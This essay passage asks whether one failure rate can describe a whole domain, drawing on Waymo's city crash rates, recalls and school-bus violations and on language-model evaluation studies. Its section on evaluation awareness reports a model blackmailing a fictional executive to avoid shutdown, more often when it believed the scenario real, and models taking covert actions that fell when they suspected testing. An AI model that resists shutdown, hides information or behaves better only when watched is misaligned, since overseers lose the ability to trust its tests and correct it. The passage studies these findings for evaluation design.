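Even if the shop keeps its agent inside the stated domain, the agent's overall failure rate can mislead customers whose requests fall in a part of the domain where it fails more often, as account changes did. A single rate for a domain is enough only if behaviour inside it is fairly uniform. Driverless taxis offer the best test of this so far, because one company publishes both its crashes and its miles for each city.

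### Waymo's crash rates by city

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's Level 4 taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its taxis had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag, whoever was at fault.

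The table shows the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles. The 95% intervals come from applying Waymo's statistical method to crash counts inferred from its rates and mileages.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's rate (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
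| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

The human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rates differ between cities by a factor of at most 1.7, and if its true rate were the same in all five cities, chance alone would produce differences at least this large nearly one time in five. If Waymo moved every car to Los Angeles, its worst city, its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.86. The shop's failure rate, by contrast, quadrupled when its customers asked for a different mix of things.

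The samples are still small enough that there could be real differences between cities. Atlanta's interval is based on seven crashes. Austin's rate fell from 0.70 in the previous edition of Waymo's figures to 0.52 after one more quarter of driving. The published figures imply three serious-injury crashes in all, which is enough to show that Waymo's rate is well below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles but far too few to compare cities. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to report deaths separately.

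### How Waymo matched the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out motorways, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police.

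It then reweights the human figures by where its own cars drive. Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, so if 30% of Waymo's miles are downtown, the human crash rate downtown gets 30% of the weight in the benchmark. This is the same weighted sum as in the shop example, with neighbourhoods in place of kinds of request and Waymo's mileage as the operational profile. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the method can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

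The choice of benchmark affects the comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted the crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco is Waymo's best city on its own figures and one of the two worst on the institute's. Waymo's study and the institute's cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they needn't agree. But a figure such as "82% safer than a human" depends on the human benchmark as well as on Waymo's crash rate, so Waymo's own rate per mile is the steadier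 claim.

Waymo is the only driverless operator whose claim could be checked this way. Companies must report crashes to the US government but not mileage, and IIHS found that no other operator voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

### Motorways, floods and snow

The 82% figure covers ordinary streets in five areas. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities by September 2026. Waymo adds a city to the comparison only when it has enough miles there. It first included Atlanta in June (Waymo, 2026). None of the cities in the comparison has much snow, so neither the human nor the Waymo figures include driving in snow.

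Motorways show why the limit on road type was needed. By May 2026 passengers could take Waymo trips on motorways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on six occasions in April, and that seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones closing off a lane on 18 May. Waymo suspended motorway service in May, Carrier Management (2026) reported. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

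Waymo updated its software and prepared to return to San Francisco's freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after three more entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. The state described the cars as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country.

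The published comparison stayed true throughout because it had never included motorways. Waymo had excluded them because it had too few motorway miles to compare. A reader who took the comparison as a general statement about Waymo's driving would have been wrong about motorways.

Floods led Waymo to shrink its domain, as Hawkins advises carmakers to do. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo began restricting its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads likely to flood. Waymo had not yet developed a permanent fix.

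### Passing school buses in clear weather

A Waymo failure on ordinary streets in Austin best tests the idea that a failure rate is uniform across a domain. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars also had instructions to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

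Waymo traced the fault in October, updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November, and reported 12 police citations and no collisions. In the same month, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling, and Topka asked whether Waymo would agree.

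NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a car that met a school bus picking up children at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and dry weather. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In November NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 update had worked, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after it.

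The street, the hour and the weather were all ordinary and inside the domain, and the problem did not show up in the injury rate because nobody was hurt. Infobae reports a related criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that aggregate safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down rare cases. A consistent injury rate across five cities is good evidence about injuries but poor evidence about other failures, whose rates can jump with one software release. Waymo's headline figures pool the miles driven on every release, because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each group.

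### The same task in a different context

Researchers testing a language model can keep the task exactly the same and change only the setting, which nobody can do on a road.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code and querying a database. A simulated user either gave the whole instruction in a single message or revealed it a piece at a time over several messages, as people tend to. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces, and the models' results on a given instruction varied much more from run to run.

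As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, and the models did nearly as well as with the original text. The large effect therefore came from spreading the pieces over several messages rather than from rewording them. A deployer can count messages, so the shop could write a limit on their number into its domain. But an ordinary customer may give her order number first and mention two messages later that the parcel went to her old address, and a domain that excluded such customers would exclude a large part of the shop's trade.

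Other changes of context make little difference on average. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models difficult exam questions with and without a promised tip or a threat. These additions generally had no significant effect on the overall score. They could considerably raise or lower performance on individual questions, though, and the direction was hard to predict. These differences cancel out for a deployer with a stable mix of requests, but they matter to anyone who wants to claim the same rate for every customer or who assumes that risk is uniform within each kind of request.

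The system prompt may matter much more. Llama's refusal rates varied widely across the assistants that Lei and colleagues built, though those assistants also had different jobs. A deployer should therefore include the exact system prompt in the statement of the domain and test again whenever it changes.

None of these studies measured a failure rate as low as one in 100,000. They show that the rates of common failures can vary widely with context. The rates of rare failures might vary less, though that would be surprising.

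### When a model recognises a test

Apart from differences in the mix of requests, evaluation awareness can keep a test result from carrying over to real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low even if every test request is identical to a real one.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Engineers had written that code on purpose, and other engineers could find it. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and reading its code would not reveal that it had.

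*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. The models tested are now more than a year old.

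A model's ability to tell a test from real use does not undermine a measured failure rate if the model behaves the same way in both. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues found a case where behaviour differed. They had models handle email at an invented company, where the models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, they had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

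If those figures are taken at face value and the model recognises 80% of a tester's scenarios as tests, the tester would measure 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 16%, when the rate among people it never suspects of testing it is 55%. The scenario is contrived, and the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since something else in a run may have influenced both.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they work for. On 26 sets of tests not used in training, covering more than 180 environments, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being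 tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert action. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement, so the low rates may not hold where the models don't suspect a test.

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, and a domain can't fix this. A deployer can't write down and check whether the model thinks it is being tested, and the test and the real service may match on every written condition. Tests built from real conversations, like OpenAI's replays, give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but a tester still has to invent any situation that has never occurred.

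### Which differences a domain can name

Waymo's problems in 2026 all involved conditions that could have been named in advance. Roadworks appear in SAE International's list of conditions that a domain may exclude, and flooded roads and school hours are no harder to describe. But Waymo learned which conditions mattered only by driving, and it learned about school buses from a change in its own software. An advantage of driving is that a company can act quickly on what it learns. Once a car had driven into a flood, Waymo could identify the fast roads likely to flood and close them to its fleet the same day.

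Software can hold some of the conditions a language model runs under to stated values, including conversation length, language, tools, system prompt and model version. Other variation, such as how customers phrase their requests, has no counterpart in road conditions. After a model gives one customer a harmful answer, the deployer can't look up the other phrasings that will produce it, the way Waymo could look up the other low-lying roads. The deployer can retrain the model or add a filter, but then has to measure the rate again.

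A domain does less to make behaviour uniform for a model than for a car, and how much this matters depends partly on the margin between the measured rate and the claim. Waymo's rate in its worst city is 1.3 times its average, but the human rate is more than five times that average, so the claim that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people still holds despite the variation. A developer who measures one failure in 100,000 and claims exactly that rate has no such margin. If the developer had measured one in a million and claimed one in 100,000, the claim would still hold in a part of the domain where the failure rate was ten times the measured one.

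### An experiment that would settle it

A developer and a deployer could test the precedent. Before launch, they would publish the domain (including the system prompt and the limits that software enforces), the failure rate they predict for the expected mix of conversations, and the groups they will use to break down the results. After launch, an outside body would count the failures in a random sample of real conversations, overall and in each group. It should also be free to add groups, because the developer will tend to list those it has already tested.

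The sample doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose the predicted rate is one failure in 10,000 conversations, and the sample has 20,000 conversations from each of ten groups. If the prediction holds, each group should have two failures on average. If the outside body raises the alarm when any group reaches seven failures, it will catch a group whose true rate is five times the prediction about 87% of the time. If all ten groups match the prediction, it will raise a false alarm less than 5% of the time. The hard part is recognising the failures among 200,000 conversations.

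If the overall rate matched the prediction and no group's rate stood out, one rate would be enough for that domain. If the overall rate matched but the groups' rates differed, the developer would have to publish a rate for each group or only the highest, which no mix of groups could exceed. If the overall rate was well above the prediction despite the expected mix, the test results would have failed to carry over, and evaluation awareness would be an obvious possible cause.

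OpenAI has registered forecasts for its chat product before a release, but it did not state a domain, and its forecasts missed by as much as twentyfold. Waymo publishes its human benchmarks and methods before its results, but does not publish a forecast of its own rate. It could register one for motorways before its cars return to them, or for its first city with a cold winter.
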